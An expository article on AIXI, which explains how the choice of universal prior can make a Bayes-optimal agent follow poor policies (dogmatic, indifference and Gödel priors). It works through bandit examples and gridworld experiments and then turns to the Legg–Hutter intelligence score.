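# How the choice of prior shapes the behaviour and intelligence scores of universal agents

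## AIXI, universal priors and the choice of a universal machine

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a method from the 1960s for predicting any sequence that a computer program could produce. The agent uses this method to predict what will follow from each of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a benchmark for what learning could achieve with unlimited computation. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) still describe it as a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI systems.

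As a Bayesian learner, AIXI needs a prior, a set of weights given to hypotheses before any data arrive. Its prior covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable way of behaving, however poor, some choice of language makes AIXI imitate it. Hutter's early work had treated this choice as a detail. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of machine intelligence, is also in doubt because it depends on the same choice.

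### The interaction loop

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

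A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. An environment $\nu$ produces the percepts, giving each percept $e_t$ a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h\,a_t)$ after history $h$ and action $a_t$. Multiplying these probabilities over the steps gives $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability of the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability.

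Percepts may depend on the entire history, but not on actions the agent has yet to take. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes much more, typically that the last observation and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Here the environment can be a row of slot machines, a game of chess or a world in which one wrong move at step 3 rules out any later reward. Such an irreversible part of an environment is called a trap, and traps cause much of the difficulty discussed later. The model also treats agent and environment as strictly separate. Leike considers this accurate for a program playing chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world, because their computation takes place in the world they act on.

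### Discounting and value

An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent weights the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t \geq 0$, chosen so that all the discounts together have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onward. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ of $t-1$ steps is

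$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big],$$

the expected discounted reward from here on, divided by the remaining weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. A value of 1 means full reward at every step that counts.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards 459 or more steps ahead carry less than 1% of the remaining weight, so the agent's effective horizon at the 1% level is 459 steps. This horizon stays the same for the agent's whole life. Under the discount $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, the horizon at the same level is roughly $99t$ steps, so the agent plans further ahead as it ages. A third option sets every discount after some step $m$ to zero, which gives the agent a finite lifetime.

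The 2015 proofs rely heavily on one consequence of discounting. If two policies take the same actions for the first $k$ steps, their values at the start differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$ in any environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that copies another for 459 steps and then behaves at random has a starting value within 0.01 of the original's.

The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value any policy reaches after $h$, and a policy is $\nu$-optimal if it attains this value after every history. An optimal policy always exists under the assumptions so far if the sets of actions and percepts are also finite. There may be several, because two actions can have the same value.

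### From a machine to a prior

A Turing machine $U$ is universal if, for any Turing machine $T$, there is a string that makes $U$ behave exactly like $T$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. AIXI's class of environments contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Listing the machines that generate these environments gives a list of the environments themselves, $\nu_1, \nu_2, \nu_3, \dots$, and $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of $\nu$'s number in that list.

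The members of this class are semimeasures, meaning that their probabilities may sum to less than 1, because some programs stop producing percepts and no algorithm can exclude all of them in advance. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. Leike and Hutter give no weight to either interpretation and call the use of semimeasures "primarily a technical trick".

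The prior gives each environment the weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, since no valid program is the beginning of another. Simpler environments get more weight, but every environment gets some. Leike and Hutter use "universal prior" more widely, for any weighting that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. The discussion below uses this wider sense.

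Averaging all environments with these weights gives the universal mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

which is itself an environment and serves as the agent's overall prediction. There is another way to get a universal mixture out of $U$. Feed the machine a program made of coin flips, together with the agent's actions, and ask how likely it is to print a given run of percepts. Each program $p$ then counts with weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length. The two routes lead to mixtures that agree up to a constant factor, though not exactly.

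As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts the weights. After history $h$ the weight of $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)},$$

where $\nu(h)$ abbreviates the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in $h$, given its actions. An environment gains weight when it gave the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one.

This example assumes that an agent can pull a left or a right lever, that each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and that only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 2 bits. The table shows the environments' weights at the start and after each of two pulls on the left lever, both of which give a reward of 1.

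| Environment | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays | Prior weight | After one win on the left | After two wins on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $\nu_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $\nu_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first pull, the mixture gives a win on the left probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 = \tfrac12$. After a win, the weight of $\nu_2$ doubles, because $\nu_2$ gave the win probability 1, twice the mixture's figure. The weight of $\nu_3$, which gave the win probability 0, drops to zero permanently. The weight of $\nu_1$ does not change, because $\nu_1$ gave the win the same probability as the mixture. An environment whose predictions always match the mixture's keeps its weight however much data comes in. The mixture's probability of a win on the second pull is now $\tfrac34$,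 so a second win lowers the weight of $\nu_1$ to $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 / \tfrac34 = \tfrac13$.

### AIXI is a family of agents

AIXI, written $\pi^*_\xi$, is a policy that is optimal in a universal mixture $\xi$. After every history it takes an action that maximizes $V^*_\xi$. Its value in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their current posterior weights. To find the action, the agent would have to search the whole tree of possible futures, maximizing over actions at each of its own moves and averaging over percepts at each of the environment's moves. This planning accounts for how future percepts will change the weights, so AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. It tries something new whenever, judged by its prior, the expected benefit of what it might learn exceeds the reward it expects to give up.

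Leike and Hutter point out that this definition allows ties between equally good actions to be broken either way, which they regard as harmless. The definition also leaves open the choice of mixture. There are infinitely many universal priors, each with its own $\xi$ and so its own optimal policy. "AIXI" therefore names a family of agents, one for each universal mixture. Recent papers tend to make this dependence explicit. Kim and Lee define AIXI as Bayes-optimal with respect to a given prior $w$, and Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write the mixture as $\xi_{\mathcal U}$, with the machine as a subscript.

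Earlier papers gave the choice of machine less weight. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter remarked in passing that his model "(slightly) depends on the choice of the universal Turing machine". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he contrasted AIXI with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open, and called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". (The same article describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could approximate its choices ever more closely. Leike's thesis corrects this: AIXI is not limit-computable, but policies that come within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of its value are.) A theorem about prediction gave Hutter good reason to think the choice of machine mattered little.

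### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $U'$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ can simulate every machine, there is a fixed string $q$ that makes it simulate $U'$. Putting $q$ in front of any program for $U'$ gives a program for $U$ with the same output. So any object with an $n$-bit description on $U'$ has a description of at most $n + |q|$ bits on $U$, and the same holds in the other direction with another string. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant that is the same for all objects, which is the invariance theorem. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, describes the same mechanism in terms of probabilities. The coin-flip distribution built on a universal machine gives every string at least $2^{-|q|}$ times the probability that any other machine gives it, where $q$ is now the string that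 encodes the other machine.

Solomonoff's distribution $M$ gives a string the probability that the universal machine $U$ prints something starting with it when fed coin flips. Suppose a program $p$, of length $|p|$ bits, prints an infinite sequence, and a predictor always guesses the next bit to be the one to which $M$ gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, $M$ gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the true sequence so far at least halves. That probability can never fall below $2^{-|p|}$, because $p$ alone contributes that much. The predictor therefore makes at most $|p|$ wrong guesses in total.

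If the shortest program has 100 bits, the predictor errs at most 100 times, ever. Move to a machine on which the same sequence needs 1,100 bits and the limit becomes 1,100, which is still a finite number of errors in an infinite run. When the true source is random, some errors are unavoidable, and the comparison is with a predictor that knows the true distribution $P$. Leike gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\big[E^M_t - E^P_t\big] \leq K(P)\ln 4 + \sqrt{2\,K(P)\ln 16 \cdot \mathbb{E}\,E^P_t}\,,$$

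where $E^M_t$ and $E^P_t$ count the errors of the two predictors up to step $t$. The surplus can now grow without limit, but only like the square root of the errors that nobody could have avoided, so its share of the total shrinks to nothing. A new machine changes $K(P)$ by a constant and leaves this conclusion alone.

Solomonoff's own bound concerns probabilities instead of guesses. The squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, stay below a limit set by the complexity of the true distribution. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter called this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

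All of these are bounds on totals. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the universality of $M$ itself rules out useful statements about how good a prediction will be at one particular time. The constant can also be enormous. If a machine has no program shorter than a million bits, the theory allows a million errors before any guarantee applies, so Leike says that no finite-time guarantee holds independently of the machine. He adds that the predictor still succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine. Troiani and Murfet's result of September 2026 shows the same pattern. On any data, Solomonoff's distribution needs at most a constant number of bits more than a given computable Bayesian model, and the constant depends on the description of the model but not on the amount of data. Given such theorems, it was natural to expect that an agent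 built on the same prior would also recover from a poor choice of machine.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to an agent

Leike and Hutter write that "there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI". A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right, so every mistake gives it evidence against the hypothesis that caused it. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if a bad prior keeps it from ever trying the better action, it never gets the evidence that would correct that prior.

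Changing the universal machine can change an agent's action even if it alters the lengths of the shortest programs by only one bit. Suppose an agent again has two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1/2 at every pull. In the open environment, the first pull of the right lever brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. In the shut environment, it brings a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the shortest programs for the open and shut environments have 5 and 6 bits on one machine, and 6 and 5 bits on another. Leaving all other environments aside, the first machine gives the open environment a weight of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3. The expected reward per step from pulling the right lever is therefore 2/3 for the first agent and 1/3 for the second, compared with a certain 1/2 from the left lever, so the first agent pulls the right lever and the second keeps pulling the left.

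The second agent keeps pulling the left lever. Both environments respond to that lever in the same way, so pulling it never changes their relative weights. If the true environment is the open one, the agent collects half the available reward for the rest of its life because two programs differ in length by one bit. A predictor with the same prior, watching someone else pull the right lever, would make one wrong prediction and then know which environment it was in.

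A weaker guarantee still holds. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as long as it follows that policy. The second agent, for example, expects 1/2 per step and receives 1/2 per step. It is wrong only about the lever it never pulls, so more experience need not help. For this reason, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a recent restatement of the theory, warns alongside its definition of AIXI that an agent with a badly chosen universal prior will not converge to acting optimally.

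### Mixing mixtures

The toy case relied on leaving out all but two environments, whereas a universal prior must give weight to every environment in the class. Extreme priors are still possible under this requirement because of a short lemma that nearly all of Leike and Hutter's constructions use.

Let $\xi$ be the mixture for a universal prior $w$ that a program can approximate from below, let $\rho$ be any environment in the class, and let $q > 0$ and $q' \geq 0$ be rational numbers with $q + q' \leq 1$. Then

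$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is again a universal mixture. The proof consists of writing down its prior. Multiply every weight in $w$ by $q$, then add $q'$ to the weight of $\rho$. Every environment had a positive weight before and still has one, since $q$ is positive, and the new weights sum to at most $q + q'$, so to at most 1.

The lemma's only restriction on $q'$ is that it must be below 1. A universal prior can therefore give 99.9% of its total weight to any one environment, however contrived, and divide the remaining 0.1% among all the others. Such a prior meets the definition just as well as $2^{-K(\nu)}$ does.

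This hardly matters for prediction. With $q = 1/1024$, the new mixture gives every sequence at least 1/1024 of its old probability, so by the halving argument the limit on wrong guesses rises by 10. A favourite environment that predicts badly loses its weight after a few observations to which it gave low probability. An agent may never make such observations, because they may follow only from actions it avoids. A $\rho$ that agrees with $\xi$ about the results of the actions the agent takes, and differs only about those it avoids, keeps its weight indefinitely, like the shut environment in the toy case. Leike and Hutter use such a $\rho$ to build their dogmatic prior.

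## Priors that make AIXI behave badly

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, however poor, as long as that policy keeps yielding some reward. Their indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike's thesis adds the Gödel prior, which stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all. All three are universal priors because they give every environment in the class a positive weight.

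### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts from any universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon > 0$. The policy can be as foolish as one likes, for instance standing still forever. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and pays nothing from the first deviation onward:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) & \text{if all actions so far agree with } \pi,\\ \xi(e_{1:k-1} \,\|\, a_{1:k-1}) & \text{if the first deviation came at step } k \text{ and } e_k = \dots = e_t = (0,0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

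The percept $(0,0)$ carries an empty observation and a reward of 0, so hell begins with the deviating action itself. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, because it can run $\pi$ to check each action and otherwise do what the program for $\xi$ does. This is why $\pi$ has to be computable. The environment $\nu$ therefore belongs to the class, and by the lemma on mixing mixtures

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

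is again a universal mixture. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight, and $\nu$ receives an extra weight of one half.

The theorem concerns any history $h$ in which the agent's actions all follow $\pi$. If $\pi$'s value in $\xi$ after $h$ is above $\varepsilon$, then $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal action in $\xi'$, and AIXI with this prior takes it.

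The proof looks first at the posterior weights. While the agent conforms, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, since $\nu$ is a copy of $\xi$ on these histories. The mixture gives the history probability $\xi'(h) = \tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)$, and Bayes' rule turns the weights of the two components into

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\xi'(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}{\xi'(h)} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

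Neither number depends on $h$, so the division of weight between $\nu$ and $\xi$ stays the same however long the agent lives. Environments within $\xi$ still gain and lose weight as usual, and $\nu$ reproduces the resulting predictions exactly. The agent therefore gets better at predicting what happens when it follows $\pi$, but it learns nothing about whether deviating leads to hell.

Now compare the two kinds of action. Let $\alpha$ be the action that $\pi$ takes after $h$, and $\beta$ any other. If the agent takes $\alpha$ and keeps following $\pi$, both components predict the same rewards, so the value in $\xi'$ equals the value in $\xi$. If it takes $\beta$, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most its weight times the maximum value of 1. Hence

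$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha) \;\geq\; V^\pi_\xi(h) \;>\; \varepsilon \;>\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;\geq\; V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta).$$

The last bound already accounts for anything the agent might learn by deviating and later use. Better planning would not change the result, because the agent in the theorem plans perfectly.

Leike extended this proof in his thesis to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture, such as the class of environments whose probabilities a program can compute exactly. The mixture over that class is not computable, so the class does not contain the single environment $\nu$ that copies the mixture. The thesis instead pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. Each environment keeps a share $\varepsilon$ of its weight, and its twin gets the remaining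 $1-\varepsilon$. These shares stay the same while the agent follows $\pi$, because an environment and its twin give the same probability to every history that $\pi$ can produce. Deviating is then worth at most $\varepsilon$, while following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$.

### A bandit with an arm that the agent never pulls

Suppose there are two levers. Each pull of lever A gives a reward of 0.3, and each pull of lever B gives 0.9. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always pulling A, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The weights are then $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$ on $\nu$ and $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.091$ on $\xi$.

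After a few pulls of A, the agent expects about 0.3 per step from continuing to pull A. It assigns probability 0.909 to getting reward 0 forever if it pulls B. Even if $\xi$ gave B the highest possible value, 1, the expected value of switching would be only 0.091. So the agent pulls A, and at the next step it faces the same comparison with the same weights. It collects a third of the available reward for its whole lifetime.

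This can happen even when $\xi$ is right about arm B. If $\xi$ is already certain that B pays 0.9, B is still worth only $0.091 \times 0.9 \approx 0.082$ in the full mixture, far below 0.3. The weight on hell is 0.909 here, but any weight above two thirds would keep this agent on arm A.

A single pull of B would rule out $\nu$, which assigns probability zero to a reward of 0.9 after a deviation, and the agent would then keep pulling B. It would lose no reward by trying B, since B gives more than A from the first pull. The agent can work all of this out in advance but still declines, because its prior assigns probability 10/11 to the pull ending all reward. Declining is correct given that prior. The mistake is in the prior itself, and Bayesian updating on the data the agent collects does not correct it.

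### When the agent breaks away

The guarantee no longer applies once $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a value of $\varepsilon$ or less. In Leike and Hutter's words, the agent then "does not have much to lose". It may still stay, however. If arm A gave a reward of 0.095, the theorem would not apply at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but the agent would stay because leaving is worth at most 0.091. If A gave a reward of 0.05 and $\xi$ was certain about B, leaving would be worth 0.082 and staying 0.05. The agent would then pull B and refute $\nu$, which would no longer deter it.

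A dogmatic prior can therefore make AIXI follow a policy only while that policy's expected future reward stays above $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number, however small.

Bad luck can also trigger an escape. Suppose arm A now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and $\xi$ estimates this probability by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. If the first eight pulls all lose, which happens about 6% of the time, the estimate falls to $1/10$ and the guarantee lapses. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$ this cannot happen early on, because even 459 straight losses leave the estimate at $1/461$, or about 0.0022.

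The same idea shows that for any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\delta > 0$, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI has a starting value within $\delta$ of $\pi$'s in every environment, including incomputable ones. Let $k$ be large enough that the steps after $k$ have less than a fraction $\delta$ of the total discount. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps. After each of them, $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value, because some environments in the class fit the history and still give a reward later. Some positive $\varepsilon$ is therefore smaller than all of these values. With that $\varepsilon$, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy $\pi$ for $k$ steps whatever happens, and its later actions change its starting value by less than $\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.01$, AIXI copies the policy for 459 steps.

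With a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, the match is exact, and $\pi$ need not be computable because a finite table can store its actions for those steps. For every policy, there is then a universal prior under which the policy's action is AIXI's only optimal action on every history the policy can produce. Calling a finite-lifetime agent "an AIXI" without naming the prior therefore doesn't restrict its behaviour.

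### Why experience does not correct the prior

The guarantee that AIXI learns the value of its own policy is a case of a theorem known as on-policy convergence. If $\mu$ is the true environment and the agent follows $\pi$, then

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as the history $h$ grows.

A policy and an environment together determine a probability for every set of possible histories. The mixture $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with a positive weight $w_\mu$, so it gives any such set at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. The predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu$ therefore merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event, given the history so far, shrinks to zero. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the policy's values under $\xi$ and $\mu$ differ by at most that gap. Hutter proved an earlier version for Bayesian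 mixtures, with convergence on average. The version in Leike's thesis holds with probability 1 and covers other learning methods whose predictions merge with the truth.

The theorem applies to any policy, but only along histories that policy produces. In the bandit with fixed payoffs, the agent never sees a history produced by "always pull B", so nothing forces its estimate for B towards 0.9. Its forecasts match its results, even though it earns a third of what it could.

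Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, so it relies heavily on its prior. If it then explores too little, the prior's bias persists. They note that adding an exploration component can reduce this bias, but with a downside that depends on how dangerous the environment is.

### A predictor that knows the answer and gives the wrong one

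Solomonoff's method does well at sequence prediction with any universal machine. Leike and Hutter turn sequence prediction into a task for an agent by giving a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise. If a policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

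Suppose the sequence is all ones and $\pi$ guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Each reward shows the agent whether its guess was correct, so it soon predicts perfectly which of $\pi$'s guesses will be rewarded, and could work out the next bit from that. It still repeats $\pi$'s wrong guesses, because it is 91% sure (again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$) that departing from $\pi$ even once would leave it with no reward from then on.

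Leike and Hutter make one exception. An agent with a constant horizon of one step, which cares only about its next reward, succeeds at sequence prediction, as Hutter had shown earlier. They explain that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". In their construction the first zero arrives at the deviating step itself, so the threat has some effect even on this agent. But on two steps out of three it knows that $\pi$'s guess will earn 0. Any other guess has some chance of earning 1, however small, so the agent tries it. When the reward arrives, $\nu$ loses all its weight.

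The exception is a narrow one. With geometric discounting at a factor $\gamma$, the worst moment to be conforming is when two wrong guesses lie ahead, and the value of carrying on is then

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, carrying on is worth 0.33. Its value stays above 0.091, the most that deviating can be worth, for every $\gamma$ above about 0.37. At $\gamma = 0.37$, rewards five steps away carry less than 1% of the weight. So an agent with a horizon of about five steps is short-sighted enough to deviate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ would stop it from deviating. Carrying on has a value of zero only when the horizon is exactly one step, and no positive $\varepsilon$ can push the limit on the value of deviating below zero.

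A short horizon does not help in the bandit either. Arm A gives a reward of 0.3 now, and the agent expects at most 0.091 from its next pull of B, so an agent that plans only one step ahead also stays on A.

### Which learners are exposed

A dogmatic prior can also trap AIXI in more familiar settings. It can keep AIXI in any loop with positive average reward in a Markov decision process, where the last observation and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, or on any arm with positive average reward in a bandit problem. Leike and Hutter stress that the construction works for Bayesian agents generally, provided the class of environments includes the punishing ones and the designer can reweight the prior freely.

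This problem does not arise in some classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent eventually returns to every state whatever it does. No environment in this class can punish one wrong action forever, so no prior over the class can give weight to one that does. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent for this class approaches optimal behaviour if its effective horizon grows without limit.

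Leike's thesis adds the condition that the agent's mixture must range only over the ergodic class. A true environment without traps is not enough. AIXI gets stuck in the bandit with arms A and B, which has no traps, because its prior also covers environments with traps.

### The indifference prior

The dogmatic prior ties AIXI to a single policy. With the indifference prior, AIXI has no preference among policies at all. The agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and, to keep things simple, two actions, 0 and 1. Starting from a universal machine $U$, Leike and Hutter define another machine by

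$$U'(s\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s).$$

The new machine reads the first $m$ bits of its input as a key $s$ and the rest as a program $p$ for $U$. If bit $t$ of the key is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at step $t$ before passing it on. It flips nothing after step $m$. The machine is universal because an all-zero key leaves every program of $U$ working as before.

All $2^m$ keys have the same length and so the same weight. If $\xi$ is the mixture that $U$ defines by way of coin-flip programs, the new mixture gives

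$$\xi'(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = 2^{-m}\sum_s \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m} \text{ xor } s) = 2^{-m}\sum_{s} \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, s).$$

The second step holds because flipping a fixed sequence of actions with every possible key produces every possible sequence exactly once. The formula therefore no longer depends on the agent's actions, so AIXI expects the same percepts with the same probabilities whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. For more than two actions, the proof replaces the flip with addition modulo the number of actions.

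To see why, suppose the agent lives for one step, and let $p$ be a program that gives reward 1 for action 0 and reward 0 for action 1. On $U'$, the program $0p$ behaves like $p$, while $1p$ swaps the rewards because its leading key bit flips the action. The two programs have the same length, so neither action looks better. With a longer lifetime, the agent can learn from its rewards whether the key flipped an earlier action, but the key bits are independent, so this doesn't help it choose the next action.

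Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and its design depends on the agent's lifetime. The theorem fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. However, extending the calculation past step $m$ shows that the first $m$ actions don't affect what the agent expects later either. An agent with an infinite lifetime would therefore choose its first $m$ actions arbitrarily and act purposefully only afterwards. By then it may already have entered a trap, if the environment contains one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $m = 459$, less than 1% of the total discount weight would also remain.

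### The Gödel prior

The third construction in the thesis targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and a claimed lower bound on the value of its own policy. A program counts as verified if there is a proof, no longer than some fixed length, that its claimed bounds never exceed the true value in $\xi$. At each decision, AIXItl runs all verified programs and takes the action of the one with the highest claimed bound.

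Leike uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal system in the proofs. The argument works for any system that cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic meets this condition if it is consistent.

Let $q$ be a program that lists all theorems of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, $q$ runs forever. At decision $k$, a machine $U'$ first runs $q$ for $k$ steps. If $q$ has halted by then, $U'$ outputs a promise of 2. Otherwise, it does exactly what $U$ does.

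Values never exceed 1, so a claimed value of 2 is always false. Peano arithmetic can prove this, and can therefore prove that if $q$ halts, no program passes verification. If it could also prove that some program does pass, it would have proved that $q$ never halts, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out, so no such proof exists at any length. AIXItl therefore has no verified programs, however large its limits are, and has no action to take.

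Since $q$ never halts, $U'$ and $U$ behave identically on every input and define the same mixture. AIXI depends only on the mixture, so it acts exactly as before. AIXItl is affected because it relies on proofs. For any single decision $k$, one can prove in arithmetic that the two machines agree, but one cannot prove this for all $k$ at once. AIXItl is also still vulnerable to the dogmatic and indifference priors, and Leike considers it "needlessly complicated". A program can approximate AIXI to within a fixed $\varepsilon$ without any proofs, and this approximation, unlike AIXItl, converges.

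### Experiments in gridworlds

In the master's thesis *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) implemented a dogmatic prior in software of the same name, a set of browser demonstrations of AIXI-like agents. The agents are Bayesian learners whose mixtures cover a limited number of environments instead of all computable ones, and they plan by sampling possible futures.

The chapter's usual environment is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One square holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75, and every step on an empty square gives a reward of −1. Agents run for 200 steps and look six steps ahead. For the dogmatic case, Aslanides gave the agent a prior under which the squares next to its starting corner were very probably traps. A trap gives −5 per step forever, while waiting in the corner gives −1 per step. The real maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and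 collected no positive reward. Aslanides reports no plot, scores or exact probability of a trap for this experiment.

An agent that could step straight onto the dispenser and stay there would earn 75 per step on average, so it would prefer waiting at −1 only if it put the chance of a trap above 95%. An agent that looks only six steps ahead and sees no likely reward within that distance gains nothing by moving, so a much smaller chance of a trap would keep it in place. The run shows the mechanism in an agent that can be built, but the short planning distance may account for part of the effect.

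*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), the better-known article that followed, cites the theoretical result but does not test a dogmatic prior. All its agents start from a uniform prior. Its experiments do show how much the choice of hypotheses matters. One version of the agent knew the maze's layout but not the dispenser's location, while another was uncertain about every square. The second explored more, since finding one dispenser gave it no information about the remaining squares. The first version earned more reward according to Aslanides's thesis, but the second did according to the article.

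The article shows an agent in a larger maze of 20 × 20 squares. The agent was uncertain about every square and had explored much of the maze, but it settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part. There was a better one in the upper centre, where it had not looked. Its prior had not been designed to make it behave badly and did not suggest that any square might lead to hell. The agent stopped exploring because the dispenser it had found gave enough reward that further search did not seem worthwhile.

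## Intelligence scores relative to a prior

A dogmatic prior can limit an agent to a third of the available reward in a bandit problem, but the same agent might do well in other environments. The Legg–Hutter score $\Upsilon$ rates a policy by its average reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. The score therefore depends on the choice of universal machine, as AIXI does.

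### What the score was meant to capture

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter introduced the score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed definitions by psychologists and others into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted a formula that would apply to any system, whatever its sensors or inner workings, and measure breadth instead of skill at one task. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people adapted it.

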